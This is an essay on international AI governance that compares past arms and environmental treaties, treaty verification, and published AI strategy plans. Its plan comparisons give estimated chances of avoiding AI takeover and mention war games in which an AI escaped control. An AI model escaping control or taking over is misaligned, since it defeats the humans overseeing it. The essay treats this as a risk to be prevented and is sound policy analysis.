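A smaller first step would be to make the existing channel more useful. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries need to agree on criteria for reporting incidents and on how to respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with nonsensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could obstruct even this. Experts, perhaps from the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023, could probably work out these details better than ministers.

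Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, objects to copying the Cold War hotline. A few states own nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command. AI models spread much more widely. By several accounts, the present channel is just an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. Yang prefers an early-warning system like those for disease, which could presumably include more countries. Such a system would suit incidents like the one in Australia better than a line between two officials, but more governments would have to agree on what to report.

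Both governments' desire to win would be an obstacle to any of these proposals. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also stressed the importance of AI in global competition (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). She thought this made aggressive joint action very difficult. Talks, an incident channel and perhaps shared testing methods are therefore more likely in the next year or two than a joint limit on training.

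### Leakage to outsiders

Even a coalition that holds together can fail if the restricted activity moves to countries outside it, a problem called leakage. How much can move depends partly on how many chips those countries have. If the United States and China stopped using their computing power for some dangerous kind of training, all other countries together could replace at most 22 percent of it (their 18 percent share divided by 82 percent), and only by using every chip they owned. If the other countries stopped instead, the United States alone would have four times the computing power needed to replace theirs.

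That protection lasts only while the chips stay where they are. Members would have to prevent their companies from selling unused chips to outsiders or moving projects to foreign data centers. The protection would also weaken as training became more efficient. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a little over four years from now a developer could match today's best model with a hundredth of the computing power.

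Users can switch to models from outside a coalition faster than AI developers can relocate outside it. Yang reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, so other users may be slower. But if a coalition without China made its members' models more expensive or less capable, its companies could lose many customers to Chinese companies, which would then have more money to spend on development.

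The Montreal Protocol addressed a similar problem with trade restrictions that discouraged companies from moving production of banned chemicals to nonmember countries. An AI coalition could refuse to buy AI services from developers not bound by its rules, or to supply them with chips. Neither measure would withdraw model weights that had already been published, so members would also need rules on releasing the weights of the most dangerous models.

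Rewards for joining, such as cheap access to advanced models or a share of the members' computing power, could also help. Nordhaus left such rewards out of his club because they invite further bargaining. For instance, if three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110. Barrett, however, thought that poorer countries needed some incentive to give up ozone-destroying chemicals.

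Countries may need only a small inducement to join an AI agreement at first. A country with no frontier developers gives up almost nothing today by promising not to train dangerous models, and it might gain reliable access to chips in return. It will give up more by making the same promise once its companies can build such models, so a coalition that wants these countries as members has reason to invite them early.

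## What an attainable treaty would deliver

Bringing countries in early helps only if the agreement changes what they do, and many treaties have changed very little. An attainable treaty is one that states might sign, with the gaps, delays and violations of past treaties. The best evidence on how it would perform comes from treaties on other subjects, although none covered a technology that changes as fast as AI.

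### The record of past treaties

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, led the first systematic review of whether treaties work. The journal PNAS published it in 2022 as *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*. Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 11 databases, checked 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and the team ended up analyzing 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

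The studies measured outcomes as different as child labor and migration, so the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by a measure of its uncertainty. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

Some treaties may have done harm. The studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and to more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences if they ignore the treaties.

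The team also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement (including financial sanctions and expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better, and Poirier mentions fewer than about five as the favorable size. This supports starting an AI agreement with a small group.

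A treaty skeptic can fairly cite this review, but it shows less than its title suggests. *Lessons for COP30* describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly the number of treaties that exist, not the number the team analyzed. The review also left out treaties between only two countries, which excludes most of the nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union and would exclude an AI agreement between the United States and China.

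Z-statistics are also better at showing whether a treaty had an effect than how much good it did, because an effect of 2 with an uncertainty of 1 gives the same z-statistic as an effect of 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.1. A treaty that prevents rare disasters might work well without having a detectable effect in the data. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied some treaties rigorously enough to detect a benefit.

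The finding on enforcement is also hard to interpret. Penalties may make governments comply, or governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep.

### Why high compliance can mean little

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law noticed that states usually keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. They blamed most violations on vague wording, a lack of money or skills, and social or economic changes that governments could not control. They concluded that treaty bodies should help violators comply instead of threatening them.

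In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected that states choose which treaties to sign. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at their concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and decides rehearsals are useless. She has not noticed that her orchestras switched to easier music. States may likewise comply with most treaties because they avoid difficult ones, which researchers call a selection problem.

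Downs and colleagues proposed judging a treaty's difficulty by its "depth," meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Many American arms agreements were shallow. The first SALT agreement with the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, including those the Soviets were still building, and left both sides free to improve their missiles. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

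In one model, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the treaty for a set number of periods. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

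World trade followed this pattern. Under the GATT, the original trade agreement, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto the ruling against it, and members authorized sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member opposed it. Downs and colleagues admitted that some deep arms agreements had no such enforcement. The START treaty, for example, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent, but the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time and might have cut its arsenal anyway.

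High compliance with an AI treaty would therefore not show that the treaty worked. Suppose a treaty required companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as California already does. Nearly everyone might obey, and the risk index might fall only from 20 to 19. The hypothetical treaty in earlier examples lowered the index to 14, although its members kept only half of their promises. Negotiators who want a clean compliance record would prefer the shallow treaty, which lowers the index by a sixth as much.

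### Three treaties and the worlds without them

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and more than 190 have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The difference between Kennedy's figure and today's nine doesn't measure the treaty's effect, because he was warning of a danger rather than estimating how many countries would have nuclear weapons without the treaty.

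*Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why it is hard to know what countries would have done without the treaty. Some countries joined because they never wanted the bomb, so the treaty did not restrain them. Others wanted it but joined under pressure, and a third group joined under one government and regretted it under the next. All three groups have reason to claim they never wanted the bomb.

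Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem in 2016 by estimating how likely each country was to join in a given year, then comparing members with similar nonmembers. They estimated that members had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 percent for nonmembers. If those figures are right, membership cut the chance by about five-sixths. But governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the matched countries may have differed in ways that no data set records. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Of 13 statistical studies they had collected, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

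The inspectors' record is also mixed. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* recounts that Iraq, a treaty member, had a complete weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb when it lost the 1991 war. Inspectors had missed the program. Governments responded by giving them stronger powers, partly through an additional agreement in 1997 that many members have since accepted. Inspectors still largely missed a facility in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. But no country has built a nuclear weapon while it was a member and under inspection. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test.

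The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the usual example of a successful treaty. According to *Lessons for COP30*, it has phased out 98 percent of these chemicals. Atmospheric scientists have simulated the "world avoided," in which the treaty never existed. In a well-known 2009 simulation, a NASA-led team assumed that production of the chemicals would have kept growing by 3 percent a year and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

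Economists have used a very different baseline. Downs and colleagues cite a 1994 analysis by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the treaty only recorded cuts that governments were willing to make anyway. Scott Barrett, who treats the protocol's trade restrictions as a success in his coalition models, also doubted in 1994 that the protocol had produced large net benefits.

The treaty probably did much more than the economists thought and less than the simulation implies. The simulation assumes that nobody would have reacted for decades as the ozone layer disappeared. That is useful for understanding the atmosphere, but as a political forecast it is a worst case, since the United States had already acted in 1978, banning most spray cans that used the chemicals. The economists were writing only a few years after the treaty took effect, before most of the later and deeper cuts,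 which included poorer countries.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not set up an inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a large secret weapons program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the facility. President Boris Yeltsin later admitted the violation (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

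President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so the convention does not explain that decision. It seems to have done little to change the behavior of the two superpowers, and it may have made the Soviet program more dangerous by reassuring everyone else. The convention now has 189 members, and it may have discouraged some of them from starting programs, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

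AI shares some of the features that helped or hurt these treaties.

| Feature | Where it mattered | How far it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce material that inspectors can count | Nuclear treaty: enriched uranium and plutonium | Partly. Advanced chips are scarce, but each year developers need fewer of them for the same result |
| A small number of producers | Montreal Protocol | Yes, for frontier models |
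| Good substitutes for the banned product | Montreal Protocol | Only a little. Existing models remain useful, but they do not replace a more capable one |
| Penalties for outsiders | Montreal Protocol: trade restrictions | Yes, through access to chips and markets |
| Violations that are easy to hide | Biological weapons: small laboratories | Yes, for research and copied models; less so for large data centers |

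The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor precedent for what advocates of an AI treaty mostly want, which is for the leaders in AI to restrain themselves. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and asked the rest never to build any, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. Argentina's diplomats called this "the disarmament of the disarmed," according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. States could probably negotiate a similar bargain to keep others from acquiring dangerous AI, but it would be much harder to get the leaders to accept limits on their own.

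### Whether states would sign one at all

Leicht thinks a meaningful preventive agreement on AI, which states would make before anyone deploys very advanced AI, is nearly impossible. He contrasts it with a reactive agreement, which they would make after some event has changed their incentives. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty and wants little from other countries on AI. Smaller powers have no leverage over the countries leading in AI. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and each may change its mind several times before a negotiation ends. He says the EU's AI Act nearly failed because of such a change. It began as technical consumer law, but when AI became a political issue, senior politicians reopened compromises their officials had already made.

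He expects leaders to reach narrow agreements in a hurry, and he gives two precedents. The naval arms race continued for more than three years after the First World War, despite its enormous cost. It stopped in 1922 with the Washington Naval Treaty, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered one country and one danger. China and Russia supported it, and Iran mostly complied.

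Both precedents are less encouraging than they sound. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington treaty as both the most ambitious arms control agreement of its kind and the one with the most violations. Japan and Italy built cruisers about 20 percent heavier than they had announced. Two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons, over the 33,000-ton limit. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew of or suspected. Japan announced its departure in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

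The Iran deal also blurs Leicht's distinction between preventive and reactive agreements. It was meant to stop a bomb that did not yet exist, and he concedes that it was preventive, but he counts it as reactive because the world had known for decades what nuclear weapons could do. By that standard, a treaty signed after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might also count as reactive, even if its purpose was to prevent something far worse.

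The events of autumn 2026 mostly fit Leicht's earlier prediction. The United States and China agreed on AI talks and an incident channel two months after the July attack, and reached their understanding on military AI in November. These agreements were all narrow, and senior politicians did most of the work of reaching them.

The July attack and the military understanding fit Leicht's account less well. The attack did little damage, whereas the triggers he had in mind were on the scale of engineered diseases or mass migration. Either governments react to smaller shocks than he expected, or the attack had little to do with the talks. There is no public proof that it caused them. The military understanding was preventive, since the two presidents were not responding to any known disaster with an AI weapon. They could agree to it in advance because it required little of them. States may therefore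 need a shock before they accept a deep agreement, though they can make shallow ones at almost any time.

Waiting for a shock is risky because the first serious AI disaster might be too large to recover from, and because leaders who negotiate in a panic make mistakes. Leicht himself points to the Treaty of Versailles, whose harsh terms for Germany reflected public anger more than expert advice. He recommends preparing short, separate measures in advance, so that leaders in a crisis can adopt some without accepting the rest.

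The chance of getting a treaty matters to anyone deciding whether to campaign for one. If a treaty would lower the risk index by 6 points but has only a 10 percent chance of coming into force in time, the campaign is worth 0.6 points on average, plus the value of any smaller agreements it produces along the way. A government deciding whether to join a finished treaty should ignore that 10 percent and consider the full 6-point reduction.

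### What keeps an agreement in force

Once states have signed, each has to keep preferring the agreement to a secret attempt to win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a simple model of this choice for two rival blocs. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth 0. There is a probability *D* that a race ends in catastrophe, which is also worth 0 to both. If one bloc cheats, the other eventually finds out and starts racing too, and the cheater then wins with probability *p*, provided that no catastrophe occurs. Neither bloc gains by cheating as long as:

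W × (1 − D) × p < 1

The paper's main example puts *W* at 1.5 and *D* at 10 percent. The agreement then holds if a cheater's chance of winning is below 74 percent. The formula gives these limits for other values:

| Value of winning | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | The agreement holds if the cheater's chance of winning is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | below 74% |
| 2 | 10% | below 56% |
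| 3 | 10% | below 37% |
| 2 | 33% | below 75% |
| 1.5 | 40% | anything |

Fast detection helps because it shortens the cheater's head start. If two evenly matched blocs began racing at almost the same moment, each would have about a 50 percent chance of winning. That is low enough to deter cheating in every row except the third, where winning is so attractive that even instant detection would not protect the agreement. In the last row, a race is so dangerous that cheating is never worthwhile.

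These limits are probably too high, because the model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit in the first row would drop from 74 to 61 percent, because leaders who could tolerate a rival's victory have less to fear from restarting the race.

The model can also be used to estimate which bloc would have to make concessions to get an agreement. Suppose one bloc is far enough ahead to have an 80 percent chance of winning. With the values in the first row, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than an equal agreement. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the other bloc, which could offer quite a lot to bring the leader in and still be better off than if it raced. If the United States is that far ahead, China would have to make the main concessions.

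Real agreements sometimes survive violations, whereas in the model the first violation ends the agreement. The Washington treaty survived years of cheating, though partly because the other members failed to notice. A state caught in a small violation could offer more intrusive inspections to win back trust, but its rivals would still wonder what else it had hidden.

States can also legally withdraw from a treaty. Finke reviewed the exit terms of past agreements and found none that specified in advance when the agreement would have served its purpose. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

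| Agreement | Exit terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years' notice after a fixed term | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Withdrawal over "extraordinary events" | North Korea left; many members do not accept that it did so lawfully |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Withdrawal over "extraordinary events" | The United States left in 2002 |
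| New START | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired |
| Paris Agreement | One year's notice | The United States left, returned and then gave notice again |

Most supporters of an AI agreement want to relax its limits once researchers know how to build advanced AI safely, so the agreement needs terms for doing so. Finke considers a treaty that caps the computing power used in training and recommends a term of five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest-constructed frontier data center.

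The conditions for lifting the cap would be hard to write. A requirement that experts consider AI safe enough would address the real question, but governments might not trust the experts or agree on what to ask them. A long period without serious AI accidents would be easier to confirm, but someone could cause an accident on purpose to keep the cap, and a good record under the cap would not show that AI would be safe without it.

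Under a five-year term, a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire. Companies could spend the last year preparing. The threat of ending cooperation also weakens as the end date approaches, because there is less cooperation left to lose. But fewer governments would sign a treaty without an end date. Finke assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and few have acted as if they do.

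### What inspectors could check

For an arms agreement to last, its members must be able to detect a serious violation in time and respond to it, according to NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* AI makes detection difficult. The same chips can run a chatbot or train a model that designs weapons, so a cursory inspection of a data center reveals little. An inspection thorough enough to tell the difference may also expose trade or military secrets. States have mostly failed to agree on limits for other technologies with these two problems, including drones and cyber weapons. Many proposals focus on very large training runs partly because they are easier to single out than AI in general.

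In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the fullest survey of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, but that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of further research. Giving inspectors more access could often compensate for technology that was not ready.

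| What members want to know | What inspectors could do early on | What needed more research in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visit data centers, count chips and install cameras | Chips that prove their own location and resist tampering |
| Whether known chips are running a banned training run | Limit the connections between groups of chips, so that they can answer users but not train together efficiently | Repeating part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust |
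| Whether a safety test used the real model | Run basic tests in secure hardware | Hardware that a hostile government cannot break into, and better tests |

Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could help with all three, and they need no new technology.

Counting chips works only if inspectors know about nearly all of them. Smuggling has already left hundreds of thousands of chips unrecorded. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers as well as giant ones.

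Some checks can rely on a sample. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a hypothetical check in which inspectors take apart one in every thousand new chips to look for tampering. If a government had secretly altered 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. The chance would be 99 percent with 5,000 altered chips, but under 10 percent with 100. Such a check could deter a government from preparing a large secret training run, but it would do little to stop someone from altering a few chips to steal a model.

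Building the rules into the chips would go further, because it could prevent the chips from being used in a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Cheating would be harder, but a side that found a way to disable the mechanism would have a better chance of winning, because it could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

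A treaty signed in the next year or two would therefore probably rely on inspectors, cameras and informants more than on special chips. These methods could give reasonable warning of a very large training run in a known data center. They would be much less likely to detect secret research, and a government that received a warning would still have to decide how to respond.

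## The realistic options side by side

An agreement with patchy inspections may still be the best option if the alternatives have worse gaps. The table compares an attainable treaty with the other arrangements on six criteria, based on how each arrangement works now or would probably work within a few years.

| Option | Frontier developers covered | Speed | Enforcement | Main cost | Danger of abuse | How it could end |
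|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National rules | Those that operate or sell in the country; few rules reach internal models | Partly in force | Fines, but few staff | Paperwork and some delay | Officials favor some companies | Repeal |
| Company commitments | The leading American companies | Weeks | Mostly reputation | A smaller lead over rivals | Companies collude against newcomers | A company changes its mind |
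| Export controls | Chinese developers, through their chip supply | Weeks to months | Strong on legal sales, weaker on smuggling | Lost sales and friction with China | Governments use them for trade advantage | A new rule, though China would keep the chip industry it had built |
| US–China agreement | Nearly all the leaders | Months for talks, probably years for limits | Each side can resume the race | Slower progress and exposed secrets | Two governments shut out the rest | Withdrawal or cheating |
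| Attainable wider treaty | The leaders and most future developers | Years | Inspectors and sanctions, weak on secret research | The same, plus a large inspectorate | An international body gains power over computing | Withdrawal or expiry |

No option does well on everything. Company commitments are the quickest to adopt but also the easiest to abandon. A wide treaty would cover the most developers, but it would take the longest and concentrate the most power. Adding up a score for each row would be misleading, because speed cannot make up for leaving out the developer that causes the disaster.

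How much speed matters depends on when dangerous AI might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, sees a 50 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). If that happens, a treaty that took four years to negotiate could come too late, however good its inspectors. Someone who expects this in 2045 can give more weight to coverage.

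Being easy to change is an advantage when a rule turns out to be wrong. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind DeepSeek-R1, which would have made the law nearly obsolete. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. But a rival government has little reason to rely on a rule that an agency can rewrite in a few weeks.

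### Three published comparisons

Several researchers have compared whole strategies in this way. They are more careful than most people in the debate, but they tend to be least critical of the strategy they prefer.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, sorted possible responses to dangerous AI into lettered plans in a 2025 post, "Plans A, B, C, and D." He and five co-authors use the same letters in *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026. They recommend Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other check compliance. Both countries would pause training while inspectors accounted for nearly all the world's AI chips, then resume it gradually and publish almost all their research, so that superintelligence arrived in 2040 instead of soon after 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that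 Thomas Larsen, the lead author, wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects the estimates for each plan. Most come from Eli Lifland, another author, who assumed that the United States would attempt the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' views.

| Plan | What happens | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
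|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by law | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

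Weighting Plans B to D by the midpoints of their likelihood ranges gives a baseline chance of avoiding a takeover of about 35 percent. Plan A raises it to 72 percent, a gain of about 37 percentage points. Comparing Plan A only with Plan D, at 25 percent, would overstate the gain at 47 points, because Plan D is only the most likely alternative. Given the 37-point gain, a campaign that raised the chance of Plan A by 5 points and lowered the chances of the others proportionally would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by a little under 2 points.

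These figures are guesses, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the details. His co-authors also disagree about the risk of takeover in the Plan C story, which Larsen and Kokotajlo put at roughly 70 percent and Greenblatt at about 20. The authors' estimates for Plan A run from 19 to 30 percent. The two sets of estimates may not cover the same versions of the plans, but someone who shares Greenblatt's view of Plan C would expect much less from a treaty than Kokotajlo does.

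The Plan A story is openly idealized. Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that America "makes only good choices" in the story while other countries follow their incentives. A government that wise would also carry out Plan C+ unusually well, so a fair comparison would assume the same government for both plans. Lifland's estimates are more realistic than the story because they cover a range of better and worse attempts.

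The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, in which players act for governments, companies and AIs. Kokotajlo says the ten or so that began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A went much better on average. Those games skipped one of the hardest steps, getting both governments interested. In the others, leaders quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, for instance after an AI had escaped. The games are useful for finding ways a plan could fail, but they are weak evidence of how often it would, because the designers chose the starting points.

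Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use ratings instead of probabilities. They work at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to stop frontier AI, then use it ("Off Switch and Halt") | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
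| Companies continue under light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Rivals slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The first row looks best partly because its ratings are for a halt that countries have managed to arrange. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but this difficulty does not raise any of the four risk ratings. A government deciding whether to pursue a halt would also need to know what happens if the attempt fails.

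They are stricter about the other scenarios. A government-led race would have to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war, keep its AI under control and prevent a power grab at home, among other things. Mutual sabotage needs security strong enough to keep terrorists out of AI projects but weak enough for rival governments to observe and interfere with them. They think light regulation cannot last, because governments will step in as AI becomes strategically important. That makes it a poor baseline for the years a treaty would cover. Europe's enforcement powers and California's law have already made the actual baseline somewhat stricter than light regulation.

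A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, calls this the broadest published plan and says the halt depends on the fewest conditions. But the number of conditions matters less than how hard they are to meet. A halt might have to last for decades, and persuading two rival governments to maintain it that long could be harder than meeting several easier conditions combined.

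Winter and Bullock compare leaving AI to the market, restricting it in advance and preparing to regulate it later. They prefer preparation, which they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on expertise, reporting systems, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They could also pass rules that take effect only if an agreed danger sign appears. Much of this would place little burden on companies. For example, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months.

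Winter and Bullock's plan idealizes the government that would use these options. They write that governments have historically been terrible at predicting technology, but their plan relies on a government noticing that a danger has become serious and acting in time. Better information and more experts would help a government notice the danger, but they would not stop companies from lobbying against action or a president from ignoring the advice. If capabilities jumped within a few months, even a well-prepared government might respond too late.

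Winter and Bullock also say that a treaty banning frontier AI development has no realistic chance in the near future and would be a bad idea anyway. They may be right about a ban, but it is the most demanding kind of treaty, so its poor prospects are weak evidence about the chances of an agreement to report incidents or inspect large training runs.

### What trying for a treaty is worth

A government can try for a treaty, but it may end up with something weaker or with nothing. Suppose the realistic baseline on the invented risk index is 20 and an attempt has three possible results.

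| Result | Chance | Risk index | Chance × index |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attainable treaty | 15% | 14 | 2.10 |
| A partial agreement | 35% | 17 | 5.95 |
| Failure | 50% | 20 | 10.00 |
| Expected value | | | 18.05 |

Trying for a treaty lowers the expected risk by 1.95 points. An advocate who compares a worst-case race (50) with an ideal treaty (5) would claim a reduction of 45 points, about 23 times as much. A skeptic who compares an idealized baseline (10) with the attainable treaty (14) would claim an increase of 4 points, and both calculations leave out the chance that the attempt fails.

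The chances in the table, like the index, are invented. For comparison, *AI 2040* gives its own, much more demanding plan a 3 to 15 percent chance.

The table assumes that failed talks change nothing, and the result is quite sensitive to that assumption. If failed talks raised the index to 23.9, the expected value would be 20 and the gain would disappear. That could happen if lawmakers shelved domestic rules while they waited for a treaty, or if companies rushed to finish large training runs before a cap took effect. But failed talks might also leave behind experienced inspectors and officials who know whom to call in a crisis. If that lowered the index to 19, the gain would rise to 2.45.

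Burdens also reduce the gain. If the full treaty's burdens were as bad as 2 points of risk and the partial agreement's as bad as 1, the expected burden would be 0.65 points and the net gain 1.3. A government should also ask what else it could do with the same effort. A federal law certain to lower the index from 20 to 18 would achieve slightly more than the attempt at a treaty, even before subtracting the treaty's burdens. The government could pursue both, but the treaty would then start from 18 and probably lower the index by less.

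### How the options affect one another

Some measures make a later agreement easier. A country with reporting laws, trained auditors and records of where its chips are can prove to a rival that it is keeping its word. Company commitments can help too, since the outside evaluators now working at Anthropic are learning skills that treaty inspectors would need.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it negotiates with China, and he regrets that *AI 2040* puts the deal first. He expects Chinese leaders to take an American offer more seriously once the United States has made some sacrifices itself, and domestic rules would reduce risk even if the talks failed. As one possibility, he suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps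 half for research and training, and that the rule might slow progress by 25 to 50 percent.

Such a rule would let China catch up somewhat. Kokotajlo expects the effect to be small, because Chinese developers copy American methods and train on the output of American models, so they would slow down too. MIRI is more pessimistic, estimating that China would take six months to catch up after an American pause. The two views are partly compatible, because copying may be enough to catch up with a leader that has stopped but not to move far beyond it.

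Investment in verification would also be useful later. Kokotajlo estimates that the first devices for monitoring data centers would cost less than $10 billion to develop and make, and would then add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Without them, inspectors could still enforce a pause by checking that chips were switched off and cold, but the chips could not serve customers in the meantime.

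Other measures, such as a strong federal law or better defenses against hacking, would do part of what a treaty would. A weak measure can do harm by persuading voters that their government has dealt with the problem, so that a treaty seems unnecessary. The White House accord could have that effect if companies neglected the audits they promised.

Plan B would replace cooperation with an attempt to win. In the *AI 2040* version, the president merges the main American AI projects and takes control of them, and sabotage leads toward war. *AI 2040* warns that a government might carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown that was supposed to justify it. Sabotage would also make it harder to return to negotiations.

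Smuggling could obstruct an agreement even if both governments wanted one, because Beijing cannot account for chips it has lost track of. Kokotajlo would therefore want the United States either to enforce its export controls properly or to repeal them. Published weights of dangerous models are another obstacle.

The baseline depends partly on these choices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence what its rival does. A government that sabotages its rival and then cites the rival's hostility as a reason to reject a treaty has helped create the hostility it treats as part of the baseline.

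### Whether small improvements lead to the right place

Choosing the better of the available options may make it harder to reach the best one, as the philosopher John Simmons argued in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He was responding to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that we can judge which of two societies is more just without describing a perfectly just one, in the same way that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the tallest. Simmons replied that this comparison is not enough for someone trying to reach the highest peak, because climbing the taller of two nearby hills may take them away from the route to that peak.

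According to the second-best theorem, a step toward the ideal may make things worse now. Simmons's objection applies even to steps that make things better now, because they may put a better outcome out of reach.

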